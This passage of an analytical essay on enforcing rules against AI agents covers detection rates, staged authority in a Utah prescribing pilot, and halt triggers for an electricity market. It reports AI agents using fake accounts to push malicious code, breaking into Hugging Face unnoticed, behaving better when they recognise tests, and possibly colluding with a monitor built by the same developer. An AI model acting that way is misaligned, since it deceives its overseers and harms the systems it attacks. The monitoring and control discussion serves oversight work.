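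Newer models behaved better in the tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models noticing that they were being tested. If the models noticed, the improvement may not carry over to real work.

According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face went unnoticed for more than a week, and a review of the attack pointed to poor visibility of what AI agents were doing. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model. A firm under attack may therefore want a model it can run itself, without waiting for a developer's permission. Attributing the attack again depended heavily on OpenAI's records and its willingness to disclose them. The European Commission's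 questions to OpenAI had not led to a formal case by early December.

Both incidents happened during tests, where developers and evaluators keep better records than most users of AI agents do. An anonymous user who runs a downloaded model may keep no records.

### Can enforcers keep up?

Some people think enforcement must fail against a far more capable agent. Such an agent could find ways to break the rules that inspectors wouldn't recognise, so p would approach zero and no fine would be large enough to deter it. It might also make itself impossible for humans to punish, like the AI in Thompson's model. Mythos 5's invalid justifications give this argument some support, since inspectors already struggle to learn from a model's reasoning why it acted.

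But an inspector can sometimes catch an agent without understanding it. If a firm doesn't deliver the electricity it promised, a meter can measure the shortfall, however clever the firm's trading strategy was. The agent also needs computing, accounts and other services that people can withdraw. The argument is much stronger for rules whose breach depends on intentions or hidden plans, such as a ban on holding back supply to raise the price, than for rules that a simple measurement can check.

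Others expect enforcers that use AI to keep pace. An enforcer can use the same models as the offender, demand records that the offender can't see, and check every transaction instead of a sample. It doesn't need the newest model on the day of release. If AI's horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the enforcer stays six months behind, the offender's horizon will always be about 3.2 times the enforcer's. That is a serious handicap, but it doesn't grow. If the enforcer falls further behind each year, the handicap will grow and detection will probably decline.

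Whether enforcement keeps up therefore depends largely on budgets, access and speed. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that the EU's AI Act provides enough of these. They argue that regulators who check a system only occasionally can't properly oversee or interrupt an agent that acts continuously. Dividing responsibility between national authorities and the EU's AI Office may also delay action, and governments struggle to pay for technical expertise. Enforcers must be able to trust the AI they use for monitoring. If it comes from the same developer as the agent, it may miss the same breaches as the agent or, in the worst case, cooperate with it.

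A more cautious position is that an agent's authority should grow only as fast as people's ability to verify what it does. Nobody then has to predict whether enforcement will keep ahead of AI capability, because the agent's authority stays where it is if verification falls behind.

The drawback is that people lose the benefits of a useful agent while they wait for better checks, and a firm that waits may lose business to one that doesn't. The approach also governs only agents whose owners ask for permission, so it would not have affected the attackers in the NCSC's report.

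### Utah's medical pilot

Utah is trying a version of this in medicine. Since 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot has let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

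The short list may protect patients more than the reviews do. If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 cases without an error it could be as high as 0.6%. Either rate would be too high for a drug that can kill, but a wrong acne cream rarely does much damage.

These stages depend on the number of patients treated. If an agent might exploit weaker checks, the designer should also make each stage depend on results. The agent could behave well while a person approves every action, then misbehave once checks become rarer. So the checks should never stop completely, and the agent shouldn't be able to tell which actions an inspector will examine.

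The market operator could use Becker's condition to set its stages. The largest gain that a $50 million fine can deter is $50 million times the probability of detection, p. Suppose the operator plants 50 breaches and its monitoring catches ten. The best estimate of p is 0.2, but with so few tests the true value could be as low as about 0.1. The operator should then limit the agent's trading so that a breach can gain at most $5 million. If it plants 200 breaches and catches 40, the low estimate rises to about 0.15 and the limit to $7.5 million. If better tools later catch 80 of 200, the limit can rise above $16 million.

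The operator should use the newest available models to invent the planted breaches. Otherwise, the test will measure how well it catches the kinds of breaches older models could devise. The operator can also use two independent detection methods to estimate how many real breaches it misses. Suppose software finds 12 breaches, staff find 10, and two appear on both lists. Staff found two of the software's 12, or one in six, so their 10 are probably about a sixth of the total. That suggests around 60 breaches, of which the two methods together found 20. The true number may be higher, because both methods may miss the same well-hidden cases.

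### When to narrow or halt a scheme

An operator should decide in advance which observations will lead it to reduce the agents' authority. If it waits for proof that enforcement has failed, it will act too late, because a fall in detection looks at first like a fall in crime.

| What the operator observes | What it does |
|---|---|
| The low estimate of detection, multiplied by the maximum fine, falls below what an agent could gain from a breach | Cuts trading limits the same day |
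| A customer, journalist or rival discovers a serious breach that monitoring missed | Stops raising limits and searches old records for similar cases |
| Nobody can trace a breach to an owner within a day | Accepts bids only from agents with a certificate linked to a solvent owner |
| In a drill, stopping an agent takes longer than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm | Halts that kind of agent until a drill succeeds |
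| An owner changes the model, its instructions or its tools | Returns the agent to the first stage |
| An agent breaks rules less often when it recognises a test | Disregards the passed tests and relies on checks of real trades |
| An outside evaluator loses access to important evidence | Grants no further authority until somebody independent has seen it |

The last trigger needs care because developers have legitimate secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The assessment still has value because METR had seen that evidence and could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't check. A regulator should ask for the unredacted version before relying on such a report.

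The triggers must also pass the credibility test. If the agents run half the region's power plants, the operator won't halt them all because of one bad drill. It is more likely to lower trading limits or return the largest decisions to human traders, so the scheme should provide for those steps and keep enough trained people to carry them out. The reductions should take effect automatically, but restoring an agent's authority should require new test results and approval from someone whose budget doesn't depend on the agent's owner. Otherwise the firm can use the pause to lobby for the old limits before anyone has repaired the monitoring.
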